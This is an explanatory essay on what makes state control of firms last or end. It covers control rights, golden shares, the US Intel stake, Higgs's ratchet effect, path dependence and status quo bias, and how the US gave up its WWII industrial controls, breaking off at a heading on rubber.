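# What makes state control of firms last, and what ends it

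## What counts as state control of a firm, and what counts as ending it?

State control of a firm is a government's power to decide, or to veto, what the firm does. A government can have this power without owning the firm, because a licence, a wartime order or a single special share can give it the same power over a decision. Governments have taken control of firms in wars, financial crises and security scares, and afterwards they have given up some of that control and kept the rest. The United States sold most of the company stakes it took in the 2008 crisis within a few years, but it still controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies it took over that same year. Historians and economists have long asked why some state control ends and some does not, and the question now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

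To explain what makes state control of a firm last or what ends it, we need to be able to tell when it has ended. People usually treat a sale of shares as the sign that control has ended, but it is an unreliable one.

### What a government can hold

A government can hold a right to a firm's income, a right to appoint the people who run it, and a right to decide or veto particular acts, such as closing a plant. Ownership and control can easily be separated, but people tend to treat them as one thing because ordinary shares bundle these rights together.

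Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994) separates income from control in a model of bargaining between politicians and managers. This gives four kinds of firm. In a conventional state firm, the treasury owns most of the income and politicians decide how many people the firm employs. In a regulated firm, politicians still decide employment, but private shareholders own the income. In a corporatized firm, managers decide employment and the treasury keeps the income. In a truly private firm, managers acting for the shareholders have both the income and control over employment.

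Control can also be narrow or broad, a distinction that goes back to Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). A contract can grant specific rights over an asset, but nobody can list every decision in advance, so somebody has to hold the residual rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher orders a number of copies from a printer and then learns that a further print run would be profitable. If the contract has no clause on a second run, the owner of the press decides. A veto over plant closures is a specific right, whereas the power to appoint managers is closer to a residual right, because managers make the decisions nobody foresaw and a government that can replace them can influence any of those decisions. Under the European Commission's *The Government Accounts*, a chapter of the EU's rules for national statistics, the right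 to appoint or remove a majority of a firm's board is enough by itself to establish public control.

### The main forms

| Form of control | Income | Appointments | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | All | All | Any |
| Minority stake | In proportion to the shares | Few or none | A vote among other shareholders |
| Conservatorship (a regulator runs the firm in place of its board and shareholders, nominally for a time) | None from the status itself; a separate rescue agreement may add it | All | Any, while it lasts |
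| Golden share (a special share with vetoes out of proportion to its money value) | Little or none | Sometimes a director | A veto over listed acts |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | The state pays the contractor | The state picks the contractor, who picks most managers | Whatever the contract leaves open |
| Compulsory production order | None | None | What the firm makes, and for whom |
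| Licensing | Usually none beyond fees | None | Whether the firm may do a listed thing |
| Dependence on state contracts | None | None | No legal power, but leverage |

Real arrangements are messier than the table. The US government has lately favoured minority stakes, and the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, lists thirty deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025. The best-known deal is with the chipmaker Intel. Under terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government took 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, with no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. This stake is close to a pure income right. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, valued it at $42 billion, or about $97 a share.

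One clause in the Intel deal goes further and works somewhat like a veto over the sale of Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The government may buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of that business. Intel is free to sell it, but at the 2026 share price, a sale would let the government buy stock at about a fifth of its value, at the other shareholders' expense.

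Conservatorship gives the state far more control. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has held the powers of the management, boards and shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since September 2008, though both still operate as business corporations. In practice, the agency reconstituted the boards and left ordinary business to them, but kept approval of critical matters for itself, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac Conservatorships*.

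A government can also draw income from a firm without owning any shares in it, much as a shareholder draws dividends. The United States licenses the chip designers Nvidia and AMD to sell chips to China in exchange for a portion of the revenue from those sales. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* discusses this arrangement alongside the Intel stake.

Every firm obeys some rules, so a definition of state control has to say when licensing and regulation count as control. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, says in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises that influence through genuine regulation is normally not control. The European Commission counts regulation as control when it is so tight that it dictates a firm's general policy, but not merely because the firm chose to enter a heavily regulated industry. Both bodies classify whole firms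 as public or private. Studying what makes control last requires a finer measure, because a government can hold a veto over one product or one plant for fifty years without changing the firm's classification.

### An invented firm

Suppose an engineering firm has $1 billion in yearly sales and pays out its entire $50 million profit to shareholders. The state owns 10% of the shares, can veto plant closures and buys 60% of what the firm sells. One of the firm's plants loses $20 million a year.

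The state is a minor owner. It collects $5 million a year, and the holders of the other 90% of the votes elect the board. Its veto matters more than its stake, because the state uses it to keep the loss-making plant open. The private owners would like to close the plant, which would raise profit to $70 million.

The orders are harder to judge. Suppose the firm keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the costs that vary with output. If the ministry moved half its orders elsewhere, the firm would lose $300 million in sales and $60 million in profit, and would start losing money. Managers who know this will listen to the ministry on matters the veto does not cover, such as where to build next or which foreign customers to turn away. But if no other firm can make what the ministry needs, the threat is weak, and the firm may have more power over the ministry than the reverse.

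European statisticians would probably class the firm as private. Under the Commission's rules, a special share counts as control only if it influences the firm's current general policy, and having other customers suggests that a firm is not controlled through its contracts. That classification is fair for the firm as a whole, since private owners decide on prices, products, pay and who runs the company, but it is wrong for the plant, because the state decides whether plants close. Control over many other matters depends on how badly each side needs the next contract.

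Now the state sells its 10%. At ten times earnings, it receives $50 million and gives up $5 million a year and a tenth of the votes. It keeps its veto if the veto rests on a separate share or a clause in the company's charter. The orders continue as before and the losing plant stays open, even though the press reports a privatization.

One thing does change, and for the worse. While the state held its shares it bore a tenth of the plant's losses, $2 million a year, in lower dividends. Shleifer and Vishny write the net cost to the treasury of such a demand as

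T = αt + (1 − α)wL

where α is the private share of the firm's income, t is any subsidy the state pays it, and wL is the wage bill of workers the firm does not need. Treat the plant's losses as that wage bill, with no subsidy, and T falls from $2 million to zero as α rises from 0.9 to 1. In their model, if politicians keep control and nobody pays bribes, moving income into private hands leads to more unneeded employment, because politicians can extract it from private profits and no longer have to find as much of the money in the budget. At 10% the effect is small. It would be large for a government that sold an entire firm and kept its vetoes.

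### Three tests of ending

State control of a firm ends legally when the statute, order or special share behind it lapses. It ends by the asset test when the government has sold what it owned, whether shares or a plant. It ends by the practical test when private owners make the decisions, even those the government would prefer to go another way. Unwinding here means that decisions actually return to private owners, so it requires meeting the practical test.

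A firm can pass one of the three tests for the end of state control and fail the others. The invented firm passed the asset test on the day of the sale, but the state kept its legal power and could still decide the plant's fate. If the state had let the veto expire and kept its shares, the firm would have passed the legal test and failed the asset test. If the state gave up both, but the ministry's buyers let it be known that they prefer suppliers who keep their plants open, the firm would pass both tests but fail the practical one, because its owners still wouldn't dare close the plant. A firm can also pass the practical test and fail the asset test, as when a state keeps 10% of the shares, votes with the board every year and leaves every decision to private owners. With a compulsory production order, there may be no asset to sell, so only the legal and practical tests apply.

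Governments often transfer ownership of a firm without a corresponding transfer of control. *Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006) uses its title phrase for this practice and reports evidence of it in a large sample of privatized firms in OECD countries.

Legal rights and practice can also differ for more ordinary reasons. If a government chose a firm's first board but has no say over later appointments, the European Commission counts the firm as part of the public sector until the government's appointees no longer make up a majority. Managers can also have wide discretion without private owners being in control. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, managers make most daily decisions with the conservator's permission, and shareholders have no say in that arrangement.

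The practical test is the hardest to apply, because a veto can work without anyone using it. Transport Topics reported that the White House stopped U.S. Steel from idling an Illinois plant in 2025 just by threatening to use its golden share, so a count of formal vetoes would miss the intervention. Better evidence comes from cases where the owners and the government wanted different things and the record shows who got their way. If no such disagreement has surfaced, the test is inconclusive, because the government may have given up control or managers may have learned not to propose what it would block.

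Intel's case also shows how a government could sell its stake in a firm and keep influence that didn't come from the stake. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company not to mistake the demand for a stake for a negotiation. The directors recorded that they found the proposed terms unattractive, and approved the deal two days later. A shareholder alleges extortion. Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate and won better terms, and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Either way, the government was able to press Intel before it had acquired any of these shares. It held grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and it could offer its goodwill, including with Intel's customers. The deal released the grants, but the government could still offer or withhold its goodwill after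 selling the stake.

### Useful control and locked-in control

The fact that state control has lasted is not enough to show lock-in, a process by which control, once established, becomes harder or costlier to end. Suppose the state took its veto because the losing plant was the only domestic maker of a valve for submarines. If the plant is still the only maker twenty years later, the veto still serves its purpose, and a government without one would want it. If the navy has long since switched to another valve, and the veto remains because the plant's 800 workers and their representatives defend it, the veto no longer serves its original purpose. Only the second case is evidence of lock-in. The ratchet effect is the claim that state power grows in a crisis and afterwards falls back only part of the way. To use it as evidence of lock-in, we need cases of the second kind, not just a list of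 powers still in force.

Even then, the evidence does not prove lock-in. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, point out that a group strong enough to keep a policy may have been strong enough to obtain it from scratch, in which case the earlier decision is not why the policy exists today. The usual explanation for policies that outlive their rationale, that the beneficiaries organize to defend them, does not rule this out. Lock-in requires the earlier decision to have changed something. For example, workers who bought houses near the plant because the veto made their jobs look safe have more to lose than they had before, and will fight harder. The test for any old control is whether the government would adopt it now if it had never done so before.

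Close votes come near to an experiment on whether adopting a policy makes it last. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), an economics blog post, quotes the abstract of a study of more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or narrowly rejected since 1900. Places where a measure just passed should differ little, on average, from places where it just failed, so a later gap between them is due to the vote itself. Passing raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. This is strong evidence that adoption itself has lasting effects. It is weaker evidence about firms, since the study covered state policies in general rather than takeovers. A policy that survives because voters adopted it may also still be useful.

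A government's purpose in controlling a firm can also change. A government that took a plant for one war may keep it for the next, and officials who want to keep a power have an incentive to find new uses for it. The safest test is the purpose the government stated when it took control. A later purpose is credible if the same reason has also led the government to take control of firms it did not already hold.

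## Why would control outlast the reason for it?

The best-known answer comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that wars and depressions lead the American government to take new powers, and that living under those powers changes what people think a government may do. When the crisis passes, the old limits only partly return, because fewer people want them back.

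### Higgs's five phases

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, had already set out the model in five phases. In pre-crisis normality, government grows slowly for ordinary reasons. A crisis then brings expansion, followed by maturity, when the new powers stay in force. During retrenchment, the government gives up much of what it took. In post-crisis normality, slow growth resumes from a higher starting point.

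The ratchet is the gap between the authority government has after a crisis and the authority it would have had without one. Suppose an index of government authority stands at 100 and grows by 1% a year. A war pushes it to 180, and ten years after the war began it has fallen to 125. Without the war it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet is 15 points, and the other 10 would have come anyway. The gap also has to last. If government then grew so slowly that it rejoined its old path, Higgs would call the whole episode transitory.

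Higgs wanted the index to measure scope, the range of economic decisions over which a government has effective authority. Doubling an army by paying volunteers makes government bigger but leaves its scope unchanged. Conscription widens the scope, and so does an order to deliver rubber at a fixed price. Higgs thought governments choose such commands in a crisis partly because commands hide costs. If a government bought everything at market prices, voters could see the full cost of a war in their taxes. When it uses commands, conscripts and suppliers bear part of the cost, and that part doesn't appear in taxes.

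Higgs accepted that agencies and their clients defend what they have, but thought this was too narrow to explain why retrenchment is incomplete. It doesn't account for changes in how judges read the constitution or in what statutes allow. It also doesn't explain why politicians would leave such privileges alone, when an ambitious one could build a career on exposing them. If nobody does, most of the public probably doesn't mind them very much.

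So Higgs gave beliefs the larger role. Officials get better at running controls with practice, while people largely stop learning how to make the market work better. Citizens who had been warned that controls would lead to tyranny see that elections still take place on schedule and churches stay open. Some businesses prosper under the controls and come to view them more favorably. Beliefs can also stop an expansion before it starts. In the depression of the 1890s, President Cleveland's administration kept the dollar tied to gold even though doing so badly hurt it politically. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs*, a crisis alone is not enough to expand government in this theory, because the ideological climate may prevent it.

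Legal precedents matter because a power can remain law after officials stop using it. In 1917 Congress let the president regulate dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and Woodrow Wilson used the power to restrict gold exports during the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same act to close the banks in March 1933, the first of the steps that took the United States off the gold standard. In the years between, officials did not use the power, so a study of government budgets would not have detected it, even though it was still law.

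### The displacement effect

Peacock and Wiseman's *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) described a similar pattern in public finance. British government spending rose from 9% of national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955, and most of the rise came in jumps around the two world wars. After each war, spending fell from its peak but stayed above its prewar level.

Peacock and Wiseman explained the jumps in government spending by what taxpayers will put up with. In quiet times, people have fairly fixed ideas about a tolerable tax rate, which hold spending below what the government, and often the voters themselves, would like. A war forces taxes up. By the time it ends, people are used to the new rates, and the government can afford things it previously dared not propose. They called this the displacement effect. They added an "inspection effect", in which war makes people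 notice problems they had ignored. For example, German bombing forced the British state to step in for voluntary hospitals, which helped to produce the National Health Service.

Wars leave pensions and debts behind, so some of the plateau in spending was unavoidable. But when Peacock and Wiseman removed these costs and then peacetime defence from the figures, the peaks and plateaus remained. They claimed only that upheavals help to explain the timing of growth in a period when government was growing anyway, not that upheavals always raise spending for good.

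A plateau is weak evidence of lock-in, as the hospital example shows. If voters learned from the war that they wanted public hospitals, a government starting from scratch in 1948 would have built them too.

### How well does the ratchet fit the evidence?

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden fought in neither world war, had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Bryan Caplan, another economist, wrote on Econlib (2014) that this objection had persuaded him to give up Higgs's theory, until he saw the Swedish budget figures. The Second World War was a crisis for Sweden even though it didn't fight, and government spending there jumped by 25 percentage points of national product during the war, compared with 35 points in the United States.

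Cowen replied that the wartime spike in spending did not move Sweden off its long-run trend. If he is right, the Swedish case does not meet Higgs's condition that the gap between spending and its earlier trend must last. Caplan answered that the trend had steepened in the 1930s, and that spending did not fall all the way back after the war.

Higgs's entry on the growth of government in Econlib's encyclopedia gives figures for government spending as a percentage of GDP, which help to settle part of this question.

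| Year | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |

The First World War fits Higgs's account well. Government spending in Britain doubled as a share of the economy between 1913 and 1920, while in neutral Sweden it hardly moved. The later figures fit badly. Between 1937 and 1960 the Swedish share nearly doubled, while the British share rose by only two percentage points. Sweden then added 29 points in the next twenty years, more than in the previous half-century, without a world war or a great depression. So a country can build a very large government without a great crisis. Higgs never denied this, since government grows in his first phase too. The Swedish case is compatible with the claim that crises leave something behind,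 but not with the claim that they explain most of the growth.

Higgs's broader complaint about such tests, made in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, is that economists keep mistaking his theory for one about spending, when the important legacies are institutional and ideological. His example is the generation of educated Americans who served in government during the Second World War. They returned to their law offices and classrooms with new contacts and a taste for power, and they influenced foreign and defence policy for decades. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because statistics that cannot detect a legacy cannot count against it either. Archival work of the kind Higgs proposed in 1985 can test the theory by checking whether the people who adopted a later measure drew on the earlier one.

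Warren Samuels, an economist who studied law and government, made a more basic criticism. He argued that Higgs's account rests on an ideological view of law and the economy that mistakes how far economic command and control extends, and that it neglects rival explanations. One of Higgs's own cases illustrates the first point. In 1934 the Supreme Court let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures, which Higgs treats as a step in the growth of government power. But foreclosure also depends on the state, since a court orders the borrower out, so Minnesota arguably changed which side it took without intervening more. This is a serious problem for any general index of how much government there is, but less so for control of firms, where we can ask who decides whether a plant closes.

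*Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) is the broadest statistical test. It covers 69 countries from 1975 to 2015 and examines how regulation and the size of government changed after a crisis in economic growth, depending on the ideology of the party in power. Both rose more under left-wing governments. On average, right-wing governments did not clearly reverse the increases later, as they should have if ideology alone drove policy. Bjørnskov and Rode read this as "some evidence" that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent whoever governs next. This is more cautious than their 2016 draft, which reported clear evidence in every policy area. The paper gives no headline figure for how much of a crisis increase survives. In a summary for the research institute IREF, Bjørnskov and Rode added that governments seem able to shrink the public sector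 only during long stretches of growth.

Other research complicates the first half of this result. An article on The Loop, a political science blog, reports that left-wing governments ran tighter fiscal policies than right-wing ones in the two most recent crises. Lindvall, who studied heads of government in 27 democracies over 140 years, found that short downturns tend to move power to the right, while long ones make a shift to the left more likely. Crises therefore affect who governs as well as what governments do, so it is hard to separate the effect of ideology from that of a long, deep slump.

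In 2025 *The Independent Review* published a symposium of four papers that extend Higgs's model. Hall and Yonk (2025) introduce it in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*. Coyne and Hall apply the model to American nuclear weapons, where a second crisis, the Soviet bomb, arrived before the effects of the first had faded. Yonk and Stamm apply it to the United States and China. In their account, each country's expansion is a crisis for the other, so neither has a quiet period in which to retrench. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, argues that the people who turn crisis privileges into permanent ones combine self-interest with moral argument.

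The paper closest to control of firms is Denkyirah and March's study of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid private companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines. They point out that federal funding for these vaccines continued after the emergency ended, although far fewer people were taking them. But people still catch the disease, so the spending may still serve its purpose. Paying for a vaccine also gives the government leverage over its maker but no right to run the company. All four papers start from Higgs's framework and apply it to cases, and his own institute publishes the journal. They are more useful for understanding how ratchets could work than for judging how common they are.

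Most of these statistics measure spending, and none measures control of firms. A government can spend half of national income on pensions and schools without telling any company what to make, and it can order a company to make shells while adding little to public spending. Higgs's point about hidden costs implies that control and spending are partly substitutes, so a government short of money may control more. Employment figures also depend heavily on what is counted. According to Peacock and Wiseman, British central and local government employed 13.9% of the working population in 1950, or 24.3% if the nationalized industries are included. The cross-country evidence makes a ratchet in state control of firms plausible, but only case histories can show whether one exists.

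### How a small start can become hard to reverse

A theory of lock-in has to explain why control becomes harder to end over time. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives the standard account. He uses "path dependence" to mean a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because the benefits of staying rise relative to the alternatives. The term is often used more loosely, to mean little more than that history matters.

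He illustrates it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Much later, with 70 red balls in an urn of 100, another red draw raises the share of red by only about 0.3 of a percentage point. The early draws are luck, but they largely decide the final mix. Nobody could have predicted that mix, and it is no evidence of which colour was better.

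Pierson builds on work by the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that four conditions produce this pattern in technology. Set-up costs are high, so people have reason to keep using what already exists. People learn by doing. Each user gains when others make the same choice. And people try to choose the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Pierson argues that all four are common in politics, and that politics has a fifth, which is that those who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their favour.

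Pierson argues that an earlier investment can be a reason to keep an old arrangement, because it still yields benefits that a new one would have to match from scratch. He is answering the usual view among economists that past spending should not affect a decision, since the money is gone either way. People who keep an old arrangement may therefore be calculating correctly, even if they would have done better to choose another at the start.

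Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that path dependence matters much in markets, because investors can profit from a better option, and patents and capital markets help them do it. Pierson replies that this argument is much weaker for political institutions. Nobody can patent a better ministry or drive the old one into bankruptcy. Politicians also tend to have short time horizons, and it is often hard to tell which part of a government is performing badly. His reply is fair, but it explains how errors can last without showing that any particular policy is one. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that scholars now apply the term to almost any process in which they can find or claim increasing returns. To avoid using it so loosely for state control, we need to identify what became harder to undo and show that control was the cause.

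### Four mechanisms

State control creates groups whose jobs, income or influence depend on it. Suppose a plant with 800 workers loses $20 million a year and the treasury covers the loss. The subsidy amounts to $25,000 per worker but costs each of 40 million taxpayers only 50 cents, so the workers have far more reason to defend it than any taxpayer has to oppose it. Coate and Morris's argument implies that such pressure counts as lock-in only if control created the group or gave it more to lose.

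Sunk capabilities are skills and organizations that took years to build and lose most of their value if control ends. A factory is a poor example because the government can sell it. Control is harder to end when the firm has lost the skills it would need under private ownership. If a company has worked for one ministry for twenty years, it may have no sales force, and its managers may not know what other customers would pay. Suppose private control would save $10 million a year, but only after $300 million is spent on rebuilding those skills. At 5% interest, the rebuilding costs $15 million a year, so the state keeps control. If the state had never taken control, the company would still have its sales force, and private ownership would be cheaper.

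Secrecy helps state control last by hiding the evidence that could be used to end it. Outsiders cannot show that a veto no longer serves its purpose unless they know what the firm makes, what that costs and what threat it is meant to counter. If all of that is classified, only the people who run the programme can judge it. Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about ordinary bureaucracies, whose officials are often the only experts on their own work. The problem grows as the outsiders who once understood the work retire. Secrecy may be entirely justified, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

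Control can last because expectations have changed, even when nobody is especially attached to it. Lenders charge a firm less if they believe the state will keep it from failing. A firm with $1 billion of debt saves $10 million a year if its interest rate is one percentage point lower, and it may borrow more because credit is cheap. Ending control would then raise its interest bill, perhaps by enough to make it fail. Voters also adjust their expectations, and this is the change that interested Higgs.

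Each of these mechanisms can also protect a privatization. New shareholders have a stake in defending it, a firm that has learned to sell abroad would be hard for a ministry to run, and investors who expect private ownership to last plan around it. Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, argues more generally that once an economic reform is in place, people move into the activities it favours, and some who would have voted against it beforehand will vote to keep it.

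### A reform that loses the vote and would win it afterwards

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows that a policy can last without any of these mechanisms. In its model, a policy can last just because people cannot tell beforehand whether they will gain from reform, even without a powerful lobby, sunk costs or irrational voters.

Suppose 100 voters are considering a proposal to sell a state firm. Forty of them are sure to gain 0.2 units each. Of the other sixty, twenty will also gain 0.2 each and forty will lose 0.2 each, but none of the sixty knows which group they will be in. The sale makes the hundred better off by 4 units in total, since sixty people gain 12 and forty lose 8.

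Each of the sixty works out what to expect:

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −0.067

They all vote no, and the sale fails by 60 to 40. Had everyone known how the sale would affect them, the twenty who would gain without expecting it would have joined the forty who were sure they would gain, and the sale would have passed by 60 to 40. If the government sells the firm anyway, people find out whether they gain or lose, and sixty of them will vote to keep the sale.

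The winners could offer to compensate the losers. If each of the sixty winners paid 0.133, the forty losers would break even and each winner would still gain 0.067. Voters who trusted the promise would approve the sale. But after the sale, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters who foresee this have reason to reject the deal.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. In their second example, ten voters are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 0.3 and seventy will lose 0.067. Each of the ninety expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes. Once the seventy find that they are worse off, they can vote to reverse the reform. But when voters reject a sale, nobody learns who would have gained from it, so the next vote goes the same way. This difference produces the status quo bias,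 which is voters' tendency to reject reforms that would benefit most of them because they cannot tell beforehand who will gain.

The same electorate, with the same interests, will therefore keep a firm in state hands if it starts there and keep it private if it has already been sold. This is why the model predicts both durable state control and durable privatization. It also meets the test for lock-in, because voters would not switch to their current arrangement if they had started with the other one. The privatizations that last should be those that leave most people better off, or at least most of the people whose support the government needs. A sale that leaves a majority worse off can be reversed once they find out.

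Fernandez and Rodrik developed the model to explain trade reform. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. This pattern fits the model, but business support may also have grown because some firms that opposed free trade closed.

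Ciccone found that the result depends on who is uncertain. Suppose none of the 100 voters, including the forty who were sure before, knows how they will fare. Each now has a 60% chance of gaining 0.2 and a 40% chance of losing 0.2. The expected gain is 0.04, so everyone votes for the sale. The bias appears only when some people already know they will win, because the rest then face worse odds than the population as a whole. Privatization often meets this condition, since the likely buyers know who they are but the workers do not know who will keep their jobs.

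The model also gives every voter equal weight, however much they stand to gain or lose. Fernandez and Rodrik note that voting is not essential, because an important interest group unsure of its own prospects could block a reform in the same way. But if those sure to gain could lobby without cost, every reform with a net gain would pass. Ministers who decide whether to sell a firm also have motives the model leaves out, such as the need for cash.

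The longer state control has lasted, the less certain people should also be about who would gain from ending it. After three years, the former owners are usually still there, and most workers remember what their jobs were like before. After thirty years, hardly anyone can say how they would fare under private owners. By this reasoning, a government should find it easier to lift controls that lasted a few years, like those on American industry in the Second World War, than controls that have lasted a generation.

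## Why did the United States give up most of its wartime industrial controls after 1945?

The United States controlled its industry more closely during the Second World War than ever before, but it had dropped most of its wartime controls by the end of 1946. The government gave up control of materials first, then prices, and finally factories, some of which it kept until 1955.

### Control at its peak

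The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942, decided who could have scarce materials. From 1943, the army, the navy and other agencies told the board how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed, and the board divided the expected supply among them. The agencies passed their shares to contractors, who passed part of theirs to suppliers. A manufacturer without an allotment could not get the metal. The board also banned the production of some goods, including new civilian cars.

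The Office of Price Administration (OPA) set maximum prices and rationed goods such as sugar, petrol and shoes. At its peak it froze almost 90% of retail food prices, according to Nuremberg Media's *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration* (2021).

The Defense Plant Corporation, a government company, paid for factories, kept title to them and leased them to private manufacturers. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* counts more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion, and puts the corporation's share of American industrial capacity at 10 to 12% by the end of the war. Its investments accounted for 96% of the country's synthetic rubber, 90% of its magnesium, 71% of its aircraft and aircraft engines and 58% of its aluminium. The armed services owned other plants directly. TIME magazine valued all federally owned war plants at more than $15 billion.

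The government owned so many war plants because manufacturers did not want to own them. In 1940 the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright turned down a government loan for the full cost of an engine plant, even though it would have kept the plant after the war. Military orders might have stopped before the plant paid for itself, and a cap on profits from military contracts made the loan less attractive. Clifford Durr, a government lawyer, proposed that the state own such plants and rent them to manufacturers, who would run them and could buy them when the war ended. The firms best placed to use the plants therefore had a reason to want the government to sell them.

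Some doubted the government would sell the plants. Senator Robert Taft, a Republican from Ohio, warned in 1940 that a government corporation of this kind could enter any business it liked and that Congress would lose control of it for good. In 1941 the president of the Investment Bankers Association suggested that businessmen ask themselves what would happen to the plants after the emergency.

### How the controls ended

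Congress planned the sales of surplus property during the Second World War because sales after the First had gone badly. The United States had no organisation for selling its surplus when the First World War ended, and it was still offering some of that property for sale in 1945, according to the Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments' *Investigation of Surplus Property and Its Disposal* (1948).

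The Surplus Property Act of October 1944 (US Congress, 1944) listed twenty aims for the sale of surplus government property. The second was to restore an economy of free private enterprise, and the last was to get fair value for the government. Agencies could not sell large aluminium, rubber, steel or chemical plants until Congress had thirty days to study a plan, though they could lease them for up to five years. For any plant that had cost $1 million or more, the Attorney General had to advise whether the sale would break the antitrust laws.

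Production controls ended fastest. The War Production Board revoked most of its orders within weeks of Japan's surrender in August 1945, and President Truman closed the board that November. A successor agency handled the materials that were still scarce.

Price control ended in a dispute between Congress and President Truman. The law behind the OPA was due to lapse on 30 June 1946. In April the House of Representatives voted by 355 to 42 for a weakened extension, after one member shouted "You've murdered O.P.A.", as the Greymouth Evening Star's *Price Control* (1946) reported. The final bill reached Truman two days before the deadline. It included an amendment by Taft that based manufacturers' prices on their profits in 1941, a prosperous year, plus later increases in costs. In *Veto of the Price Control Bill*, Truman (1946) described his choice as one between "inflation with a statute and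 inflation without one", and he refused to sign the bill.

The controls lapsed, and food prices rose by 14% in less than a month. On 25 July Truman signed a second bill, which restored price control but created a three-man board to decide which goods should stay controlled. When ceilings on meat prices returned in late summer, farmers kept their animals off the market and butchers ran out of meat. Truman lifted the meat controls in mid-October. In early November the Democrats lost both houses of Congress, and within days Truman ended nearly all the remaining price controls except those on rent, sugar and rice.

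The government took longer to give up its plants. By March 1948 it had declared 1,257 of them surplus and disposed of 770, about half of the total by cost. It recovered 39% of what it had spent on those 770, though the easiest plants to sell probably went first. In a wartime survey that TIME reported, business executives had guessed that it would recover only 27%.

Some of the other plants stayed in state hands for years although nobody was trying to keep them there. The world's largest magnesium plant, at Henderson, Nevada, stopped making magnesium in 1944. Its only likely use after that was making chemicals, which would have required cheap electricity. By 1947 the disposal agencies had not taken adequate steps to secure any, and the plant's upkeep was costing $2.4 million a year.

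By then the armed services wanted to keep some control over plants they might need in another war. They listed these plants and insisted on a "national security clause" in the sale contracts. Under the clause, the buyer could not alter the plant so much that it could no longer serve its wartime purpose, and the plant would return to government ownership in an emergency. The agency selling the plants objected that the clause lowered prices, but a law of August 1947 settled the dispute in the services' favour. In April 1948 Truman stopped the sale of all other surplus plants for thirty days while officials decided which of them also needed the clause.

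### Aluminium

The government used its aluminium plants to create rivals to Alcoa, which until 1941 was the only American producer of new aluminium. Alcoa had built many of these plants during the war. In March 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but it put off any remedy until the government had disposed of its plants.

The government had to work to find rivals for Alcoa. Alcoa held patents on a process that the government's plant at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, needed for low-grade ore. According to TIME, Alcoa's refusal to license them blocked a lease to Reynolds Metals, a smaller producer, until the two sides settled. W. Stuart Symington, who was in charge of surplus property, asked Congress to let the government bear most of the losses of companies that took over the plants. Reynolds eventually took its lease without a subsidy. Kaiser, a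 newcomer to the industry, leased its main plants in 1946 and in 1949 paid $36 million for three plants that had cost $90 million.

The ruling on the remedy in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Knox 1950) found that Alcoa now had 51% of capacity, Reynolds 31% and Kaiser 18%. Judge Knox concluded that the government had cared more about creating competition than about recovering its money. However, the business historian George David Smith notes that aluminium may have cost more because Alcoa had to shelter less efficient producers.

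Kaiser's purchase of its plant at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, met the asset test for the end of state control but did not fully meet the legal test. The security clause required Kaiser to maintain the plant's full capacity until July 1964 unless the Secretary of Defense released it from this obligation. Kaiser decided what to make and whom to sell to, but it could not scrap equipment it did not need. Knox put the cost of maintaining the idle equipment at more than $100,000 a year but did not consider it a serious handicap in competing with Alcoa.

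Aluminium was unusual. Cain and Neumann (1981), in *Planning for Peace*, suggest that the surplus sales as a whole did not reduce industrial concentration. They argue that a government that wants to reduce concentration should try to do so while it builds up war industry rather than afterwards, though this costs substantially more.

### Why rubber took until 1955

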